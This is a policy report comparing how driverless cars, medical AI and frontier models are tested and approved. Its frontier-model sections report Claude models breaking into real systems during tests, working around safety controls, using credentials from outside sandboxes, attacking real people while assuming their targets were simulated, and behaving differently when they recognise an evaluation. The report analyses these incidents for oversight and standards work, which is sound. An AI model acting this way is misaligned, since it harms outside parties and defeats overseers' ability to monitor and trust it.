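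Developers can get answers sooner by counting more common events, such as injuries or near misses. The European Commission has tested measures of this kind on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance. But the dataset comes from human drivers, and an automated car might keep a safe distance and crash for another reason.

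### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the best record to examine. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% lower, or 841 fewer injury crashes over the whole distance. The figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

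The human figure is an estimate, which Waymo's researchers built in four steps:

1. They took police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. They counted vehicles in crashes, not crashes. Two human drivers who collide both contribute to the human mileage, whereas a Waymo usually collides with a car outside its own fleet.
3. They raised the injury figure because people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police.
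4. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since crash rates vary a lot within a city.

Each step is open to debate, but the result doesn't depend on any obvious one. Without the correction for unreported crashes, for example, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the analysis.

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to compare fatal crashes on their own, so it groups them with crashes that cause serious injuries. Together, these fell by 95%. Waymo also compares its cars with the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The UN's competent and careful driver presumably crashes less often. An 82% reduction makes it plausible that Waymo would meet the UN standard, but doesn't prove it.

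Pooling all the miles can also hide a recent decline in safety. If a new software version had doubled the injury rate over the last ten million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from about 82.2% to 81.6%. Waymo acknowledges that it combines versions, because splitting the data would leave too few crashes to compare.

Independent researchers broadly support the company's conclusion. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. They read the crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly the reduction Waymo itself reports.

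IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 76% lower than for humans in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. A San Francisco resident might reasonably care more about the local figure than the average across cities.

Critics point to other gaps. Robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are on board to get hurt, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and airbags in its cars deploy whether or not anyone is inside. This is a good answer, but Waymo has no comparable one for freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. IIHS also had to leave freeways out because Waymo didn't offer driverless rides on them during the study.

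The evidence also doesn't cover other companies. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo supplies its mileage voluntarily, so outsiders can't calculate its rivals' crash rates. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues had to read and classify incidents by hand, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

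### The freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In another incident, a driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite corrective action.

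Waymo said the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collision. It also paused freeway driving in its other markets, the second time in 2026 that safety problems had led it to stop freeway rides (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

None of this contradicts the 82% figure, which counts crashes with injuries on city streets. It leaves out a car that drives through a closed lane without touching anyone, although the next car to do so might hit a road worker. A passenger would be wrong to apply the average to every road and situation.

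Total mileage is a poor guide to how safely driverless cars handle rare conditions, because the evidence depends on how often the cars have met them. If a fleet comes across a freeway closure once every 5,000 miles, a million freeway miles include only 200 closures. Even if the cars made no mistakes at those closures, the zero-failure rule would only exclude an error rate above 1.5%. At that rate, a fleet that met 200 closures a day would drive into three of them.

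Waymo's testing before it expands includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, and the company says it checks each new configuration against acceptance criteria in its safety framework before release. Its public safety data don't include the criteria for roadworks or the number of closures its cars had handled before they carried passengers on freeways. To support a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000 closures, its cars would have needed to handle about 3,000 varied and realistic closures without a mistake, including some that police had set up without cones.

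## Frontier models and what their developers show governments

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Unlike a driverless taxi, they have no particular job. The American developer Anthropic released one, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model had already helped engineers migrate software, designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

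Each of these uses would need its own test and pass mark, and customers will find thousands more. Developers therefore assess instead whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, whatever people use it for. This makes the assessment manageable, but whoever builds a product on the model has to judge whether it is fit for purpose. A law firm can find a legal benchmark score in Anthropic's documents for the previous version, but it has to decide for itself whether the model is good enough to review a contract.

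The model also comes in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Test results for one version may not hold for the other, so testers have to state which one they used.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Anthropic publishes three main kinds of safety document, and other leading developers publish similar ones. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and commits the company to testing its models against them. Each new model comes with a system card that reports the test results. The company also periodically publishes a risk report, in which it argues from all its evidence how dangerous its models are, including those it hasn't released.

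The thresholds are the closest these documents come to acceptance criteria. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, explains two of them. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

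It reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2, based partly on an exercise in which people used the model on difficult research tasks. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the new system card. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no submission had ever scored more than three out of ten for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were.

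These are opinions and estimates, and a comparison group working without the model would have given stronger evidence. Mowshowitz summarizes the method as "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

A developer can even treat a result within the range of a threshold as inconclusive. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish strong models from very strong ones, and because the targets were simulated people. Those are good reasons to distrust the test, but a car seat with a head-injury score of 1,004 fails, and its maker can't reclassify the result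 after seeing it.

In August 2026, Anthropic also revised its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that a company must sometimes be able to relax its rules, since otherwise it would never dare to write strict ones. But Mowshowitz argues that the bar for changing them should be much higher than it is, especially for changes made in response to a pending event.

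### How Anthropic arrives at "low"

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as "low". Misalignment here roughly means that a model acts in ways a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The new system card updates a detailed argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which was published in August and mainly covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2.

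Anthropic first divides the risk into three kinds of misalignment. One is the kind it already knows about. Another is unknown and pervasive, meaning that it would appear across a broad range of situations. The last is unknown and context-dependent, so it would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for testers to miss. The total risk is then

$$R=\sum_{k} P_k\,H_k\,U_k$$

where $P_k$ is the probability that misalignment of kind $k$ exists, $H_k$ is the harm to expect if it does, and $U_k$ is the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The company supports its rating with eight claims about these terms and about risks the formula leaves out. Critics have gone through the claims individually, among them Mowshowitz and a post on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

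| Anthropic's claim | Weak point |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Anthropic concedes that they may be stronger than it believes |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Mowshowitz accepts this only for active, catastrophic harm |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Models may behave differently when they recognise a test |
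| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Anthropic is less confident of this than of claim 3 |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 | Monitoring has missed real incidents |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the kind in claim 3 | Misalignment that is pervasive but unknown has already escaped detection |
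| 7. The company has considered the right threats | A model could do harm in a way that isn't on the list |
| 8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | *making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds the argument unsatisfying |

To support claim 3, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, a review of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment, which is a large set of tests of the model's behaviour. None of these would be convincing alone, but together they make it hard to believe that a model misbehaves everywhere and nobody has noticed. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks both outsiders and insiders are "pretty blind", broadly accepts the claim.

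Words like "very unlikely" are harder to combine than numbers. For illustration, suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1%, puts the chance of catastrophe given such misalignment at 10%, and thinks safeguards would fail in 40% of cases. The product is 0.04%. Another reader could accept the same wording but use 5%, 30% and 60%, which gives 0.9%, more than 20 times as much. The claims also aren't independent. Anthropic acknowledges that if claim 1 is false, many of the others fail with it, so a reader can't treat them as eight separate layers of protection.

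In April, Anthropic rated the risk from an earlier model, Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It raised the rating to "low" in August because of several security incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The argument would still have supported "very low" for the risks covered by claims 1 to 6, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" in claim 8, so the overall rating couldn't have been lower.

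### The incidents behind the change

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

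The company found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed the model could have got online. That search missed another set of transcripts, and the company discovered a fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August while assembling records for the non-profit evaluator METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

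The second search is impressive and makes a large undiscovered problem of this type unlikely. But the incidents weaken claim 5, because the company's argument depends on noticing misbehaviour in time. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed the first three incidents only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

Records of ordinary use give a different kind of evidence. While using Mythos 5.1 internally, Anthropic found cases of the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own, which is reassuring about its motive. But that rate would still allow up to 1,000 cases in ten million responses, and it includes only the cases the monitors caught. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the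 properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

The newest model did better on one related test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. The improvement over Mythos 5 is too large to be due to chance unless the test had very few scenarios, but it is difficult to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested.

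### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate but had no external validity. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to do this, but a language model could come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

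The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and published its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

Let $a$ be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, $f_T$ its failure rate in those runs, and $f_R$ its failure rate when it takes the situation for real. The rate that testers observe is

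$$f = a f_T + (1-a) f_R$$

With $a$ at 0.96, a model that never failed when it suspected a test but failed 5% of the time otherwise would fail only 0.2% of test runs. Normally, 1,000 runs without a failure would rule out a true failure rate above about 0.3%. But if the model's behaviour depends on its suspicion, only 40 of those runs are evidence about ordinary use, and they rule out only rates above about 7%.

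This is close to a worst case, because a model can consider the possibility of a test, dismiss it and carry on as usual. Anthropic's own tests come closer to measuring whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, the company found that this awareness was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, takes these figures from the system card and objects that Anthropic offers little estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

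A model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse rather than better. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

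Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because otherwise a developer could dismiss every bad result as a misunderstanding and accept every good one. Good results need a further check: evaluators could run the same scenario in versions that look more and less like a test, then report the difference in behaviour. If there were no difference, the 96% would matter much less.

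### Safety cases for frontier models

Anthropic's eight claims are close to a safety case, the structured argument that driverless-car developers already use. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the model is trustworthy although capable of causing one, or credible AI advisers vouch for the model. Anthropic uses the first three. Claim 1 is mostly about inability, claims 5 and 6 are about control, and claim 3 is about trustworthiness.

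The format suits frontier models because an argument can combine a laboratory test, a record of real use and a judgement about training, which no single score can do. Critics can also dispute individual claims, which they could not do if told only that the model had passed its safety tests. Mowshowitz could accept claim 3, doubt claim 5 and reject claim 6, and readers can see how much of the rating depends on each.

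However, the company that writes the argument also wants to release the model. It chooses the claims, gathers most of the evidence and decides how to word the rating. It ran most of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house. Mowshowitz expects developers to rationalise whenever they rush towards a release. Britain's Nimrod aircraft also had a safety case, and the people who wrote it already assumed that the aircraft was safe.

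A list of threats can encourage the same mistake. Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research and interference in the decisions of major governments. Mowshowitz compares this approach to testing a model on questions it has already seen. Showing that these eight threats are under control is weak evidence about unanticipated ones. Much of the damage from a recent incident at OpenAI, which led to a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, was incidental. Anthropic's threat model covers intentional harm, so it would have excluded most of that damage.

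Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has examined Anthropic's earlier claim that its tests would probably have detected coherent misalignment in Mythos Preview. It suggests that such assessments aren't yet critical, because models at that level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, the rating of "low" may well be correct, but the tests provide little of the support for it. That would be a poor precedent for more capable models, for which there will be less reason to assume that a catastrophe is unlikely.

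Anthropic's process appears to be more than a formality. The company raised its own risk rating, published embarrassing incidents and effectively told Axios' readers that it had a stronger model it did not plan to release. But none of this shows what evidence would have made it stop a release. Writing that down before testing would be the best protection against rationalisation, and the only drawback is that the company would be less free to change its mind.

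### What outside evaluators may see and publish

An outside evaluator can challenge the argument if the developer lets it see enough and publish what it finds. Anthropic's August risk report included a review written by Claude, which is not independent. METR also reviewed the section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report and that their review was "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change any of its own conclusions.

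If a company can veto the publication of bad reviews, the public can't conclude much from seeing only tolerable ones, even if the company never uses its veto. The terms have since improved, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (both 2026) describe.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the August report | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact anything |
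| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six staff with access similar to employees' | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, announced in November | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | They publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic likens the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison fits METR's access but overstates its power, because a bank can't remove its examiner, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and fewer rights to publish. METR also works for both companies, which gives it useful experience but means that two of the most important developers depend on the judgement of one small organisation that needs their cooperation.

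The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of independent evaluation organisations. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. It covers the relationship between evaluator and developer, so an evaluator could meet all of its conditions and still have to devise the test and decide what counts as a good result. Even so, readers can give the findings roughly the right weight if they know who paid, who could edit the text and what the evaluator was unable to see. METR's opening statement on the August review is a good model of this kind of disclosure.

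### The European code of practice

Developers that sell frontier models in the European Union must also report to the European Commission. In July 2025 the Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, written by independent experts. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes to include any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations.

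A developer that signs this chapter sends the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and, for each such model, a report. In the report, the developer has to justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, describe its evaluations and safeguards, and include any reports from outside evaluators. It must also describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which addresses the worry about hidden assumptions. The public may get a summary of the report.

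An appendix to the code demands that evaluations have three qualities, and the tests of Claude models show how each can fail:

- **Internal validity** means that a result is true of the test setting and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. The cybersecurity tests that were accidentally online lacked it.
- **External validity** suffers when a model behaves differently because it suspects an evaluation.
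- **Reproducibility** means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. Outsiders can seldom check this without access to the exact version of the model that the developer tested.

Developers must also use qualified teams, bring in independent evaluators and make a serious effort to bring out a model's full abilities. They may skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find a suitable evaluator after a proper search. These requirements for the quality of testing are stronger than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. But each developer defines its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable, so the code doesn't set a pass mark for Mythos 5.2 either.

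The Act allows developers to rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The code gives no presumption of conformity, because it is neither a harmonised standard nor a common specification. The Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers both these duties and those under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The Californian law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, but lets them choose which tests to use.

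### Testing by the United States government

The federal government began with voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a new institute at NIST, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to their major models before and after release. The agreements let government specialists test for dangers that a company may know little about, such as those involving classified knowledge of weapons, but they didn't oblige anyone to act on the results.

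In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The same month, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

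Nobody outside the process can say what a model must do to pass. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). There is a case for keeping some test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them and details of a weapons test could help an attacker, but it doesn't apply to the pass mark or the list of risks. NHTSA publishes the sled speed and the dummy's head injury limit for its car seat crash tests, and this makes car seats safer. Without published criteria, a developer can't prepare, an outside expert can't object to a lax test, and a company that loses a month of sales can't tell whether the safety evidence was the reason.

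Congress has three major proposals before it, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would demand:

| Proposal | Main provisions for assessing models |
|---|---|
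| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act would solve the access problem most directly, since its evaluators would answer to the government, not the company they were examining. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 about ten weeks apart. The MONITOR Act would force the government to set criteria sooner. An agency that refuses to approve a model has to give a reason that will survive a legal challenge, and the evaluators' unease probably won't be enough. The agency would need to state which evidence it expects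 from a developer and what result it considers good enough.

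## Why assessment standards lag behind process standards

No American agency has yet had to publish a pass mark for a frontier model, and pass marks are rare for other AI products too. The table compares the seven cases. It uses American device clearance as the standard for medical AI and the United Nations rules for driverless cars.

| Case | Intended purpose | Test method | Acceptance criterion | Who tests | Monitoring after release |
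|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Any use of AI | Audit of the management system | The company's own | The company tests its products; outside auditors check the company | The company's own checks |
| EU high-risk AI | A listed sensitive use, such as hiring | The provider's test plan | The provider's own, fixed in advance | Usually the provider | The provider's plan; most duties start in December 2027 |
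| NIST guidance | Any | The evaluator's choice | None | Anyone; NIST in its own programmes | Optional |
| Cleared medical AI | One stated medical task | Usually comparison with an earlier device | At least as safe and effective as that device | The maker; the FDA reviews the results | Mainly recalls |
| Face recognition | Matching faces | ISO/IEC 19795 | None; the user picks a threshold | NIST and other laboratories | No routine error rates from police use |
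| Driverless cars | All driving in defined conditions | Safety case with simulation, track and road tests | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver | The developer; an authority reviews the case | Incident reports and yearly data |
| Frontier models | None in particular | Tests for dangerous abilities | The developer's own thresholds | The developer, invited evaluators and governments | The developer monitors use |

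In five of the seven cases, the developer, the evaluator or the user decides what result is good enough. The exceptions are medicine and driving, where an authority must approve the product before sale, but even there the criterion is a comparison rather than a figure.

In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis on the European system, Gornet (2025) sorts AI standards into governance, information and performance standards. Performance standards would state the result a product must reach, but Gornet lists "None" under examples of them.

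Assessment standards lag in two ways, and an explanation for one may not explain the other. Some products, such as health chatbots, lack a good test. Others, such as face recognition software, have a good test but no agreement on what result is good enough.

### Immature science

Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, compare machine-learning systems to the human body. Engineers have to judge these systems mostly by testing them as a whole, and good results in familiar situations may not carry over to new ones. Pouget and Zuhdi think this is why many AI standards concentrate on governance and stay vague about technical limits. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, add that the same model can give different outputs for the same input. Two laboratories therefore need an agreed range of acceptable variation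 before they can confirm each other's results.

Health chatbots and frontier models support this explanation, because it would be hard to write a good test for either today. In the Oxford-led trial, chatbots' results on exam questions and with simulated patients did not predict how real people would fare using them. In nearly every run of one evaluation, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested.

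Face recognition counts against the explanation that the science isn't ready. The science was good enough for a test-method standard in 2006, but nobody has added a pass mark since. The sepsis model also counts against that explanation. University of Michigan researchers evaluated the model with ordinary statistics, but nobody had been required to do so. Comparing how often hiring software rejects men and women takes only arithmetic and enough applicants.

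Gornet considers pass marks "nearly impossible" for AI at present because the systems are probabilistic and their results depend on the situation and the training data. But pass marks already exist for some probabilistic products, such as diagnostic tests, which give some people the wrong result. Pouget and Zuhdi describe an EU specification for tests that diagnose HIV or SARS-CoV-2. It fixes the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts carry them out, what to record, and the thresholds a test must exceed. These tests are easier to regulate than AI because each has a single purpose and doesn't change after a software update.

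### Too many purposes

ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's general drafts and frontier models all support the argument that no single test could cover AI's many uses. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

The argument is much weaker for single-purpose products. The FDA regulation for stroke-flagging software covers only programs that flag urgent findings on medical scans, yet it sets no minimum sensitivity for strokes or any other finding. Ranking job applicants is also a fairly narrow task.

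Some of the variety arises because the Commission didn't request standards for particular uses, such as hiring. Gornet recommends refocusing the work on particular uses, where a standard can take account of context. Those uses would have to be defined quite narrowly. An airport gate and a camera filming a crowd may run the same face recognition software, but they need different thresholds. A single pass mark might therefore work for comparing passers-by with a police watchlist, but not for all face recognition.

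### Slow committees

According to Pouget and Zuhdi, a standard usually takes about three years to develop and often more than five to update. Anthropic released its last two Mythos models about ten weeks apart. At that rate, it would release about 15 more versions before a committee that started work today finished a standard.

Companies then need time to apply the standard. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study, puts the time needed to implement one standard at 6 to 12 months.

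Some of the delay comes from procedure. Gornet interviewed 16 members of JTC 21, the European AI committee, and one recalled that it took two years to write two paragraphs of a proposal. Another said that experts can stall a standard on purpose by spending three hours on a single paragraph and returning to it until the others give up.

Slow procedure explains why all the standards are late, but not why the ones on testing come last, since process standards go through the same committees. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) reports that a dispute over using ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the start of work on the European quality-management standard by more than a year. That standard was still the first harmonised standard to be finished.

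Rapid change also affects test results more than test methods. Developers keep sending NIST new face recognition algorithms, and the method in ISO/IEC 19795 still works because it specifies how to count errors, however the software works. The FDA's change-control plans likewise apply fixed criteria to changing software. The method used for a report on Mythos 5.1 can remain valid even if the report is out of date after ten weeks.

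### A political choice

According to Pouget and Zuhdi, members of the European committees are reluctant to set limits for risks to fundamental rights because they feel they lack both the expertise and the authority. *Role of Standards* (2024), by the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, describes a similar hesitation among standards bodies in general. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge treat how much bias is acceptable as an ethical question beyond these bodies' technical expertise.

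Gornet argues that committees are right not to set a limit on unfairness. Such a limit would in effect permit some discrimination, which isn't legally acceptable, and a company could stop improving its product once it was "fair enough". Gornet thinks a standard should instead require companies to measure and disclose fairness in the same way, and leave regulators and judges to decide what is acceptable in each case.

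This explanation fits hiring software and police face recognition well. However, the police example also shows a drawback of leaving the figure out, because police chiefs then chose the threshold in private, and the choice was just as political as before.

The explanation is less convincing for physical safety. A government agency set the limit on head injury in car-seat tests, which also meant deciding how much harm to children is tolerable. The FDA has experts and legal authority, but it didn't set a minimum sensitivity for stroke software. The governments that negotiated the UN driving rules chose the standard of a "competent and careful" driver over fixed pass marks. Officials seem to avoid these decisions too, perhaps because they could be blamed for the figure they choose. An agency that required 90% sensitivity would publicly accept that the software may miss one stroke in ten.

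The EU's arrangement also lets lawmakers and standards bodies leave difficult decisions to each other. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found that lawmakers expected standards to clarify the AI Act's requirements, but that neither the Act nor the standards were likely to answer the hard political questions those requirements raise.

Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the Commission could set limits itself, with help from civil society. For example, a consistent 20% difference in job evaluation scores between protected groups could trigger an investigation. The threshold for access to medical services could be much lower. This would partly answer Gornet's objection, because a company below the threshold would not automatically be cleared. Karen Yeung, a law professor, and a co-author also want the Commission to take charge of politically contested standards, according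 to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.

### Data and access

Outsiders need access to a product to test it and data to judge its record. Limited access is clearest with frontier models. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, it had only the company's own text. Among American robotaxi companies, only Waymo voluntarily discloses the mileage that outsiders need to calculate a crash rate.

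In other cases, the developer held much less of the evidence. The Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's patients, and hundreds of other hospitals presumably had suitable records too. An employer could run its old job applications through hiring software before buying it. Face recognition companies voluntarily submit their software to NIST, probably because a high ranking helps them sell it.

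Poor access explains why some tests are missing, but not why existing tests lack pass marks. NIST had millions of photographs and hundreds of algorithms, but no one was responsible for publishing an acceptable error rate.

### Who writes the standards

The last explanation is that companies dominate the committees and prefer flexible rules. JTC 21 has over 1,000 experts, according to Hennessy and Mügge, but published counts of its members vary.

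Corporate Europe Observatory used LinkedIn and other online sources to find 143 people who appeared to be members of the committee. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 16% came from academia and think tanks, and 9% from civil society. The list is incomplete because some members don't mention the committee online.

Gornet had membership data for one working group with 218 members. Three in four were from what the thesis calls the private sector, which includes everyone outside government and universities, even consumer groups and trade unions. Transnational companies accounted for almost a third. In the committee's own questionnaire, groups other than industry made up the majority. Industry's share depends heavily on how consultants and "independents" are classified, so these figures conflict less than they appear to.

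In its written answers to the campaign group, the European Commission (2025) accepted that industry was still in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said its officials were following the work much more closely than usual.

Membership is a poor guide to influence, since most members only follow the discussions. One of Gornet's interviewees estimated that about 15 people were really active across all the working groups. An officer on a national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that at most five people write the standards. With so few authors, it matters a great deal who has the time and money to attend. *Generative AI and international standardization* notes that people from civil society often have to fit the work around other responsibilities and find money for travel, while companies send full-time specialists. Even reading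 the standards is expensive. NTIA found that buying the 11 standards cited in comments to the agency would cost over $1,700.

There is some direct evidence that companies use this advantage to keep requirements loose. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants "prefer standards that focus on best practice rather than enforceable requirements". A Microsoft employee edited both ISO/IEC 42001 and the corresponding European project. One of Gornet's interviewees said industry experts kept metrics out of standards by claiming that the field wasn't mature enough, so the first explanation may sometimes be a bargaining position.

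The same interviewee described seven people from different countries objecting to a proposal within ten seconds. All seven worked for the same company, under the same team leader. Corporate Europe Observatory reports a very similar story, possibly from the same person. Most claims about the companies' motives come from anonymous rivals and critics, although an industry expert told Gornet that "when you are doing standardisation, you are doing lobbying".

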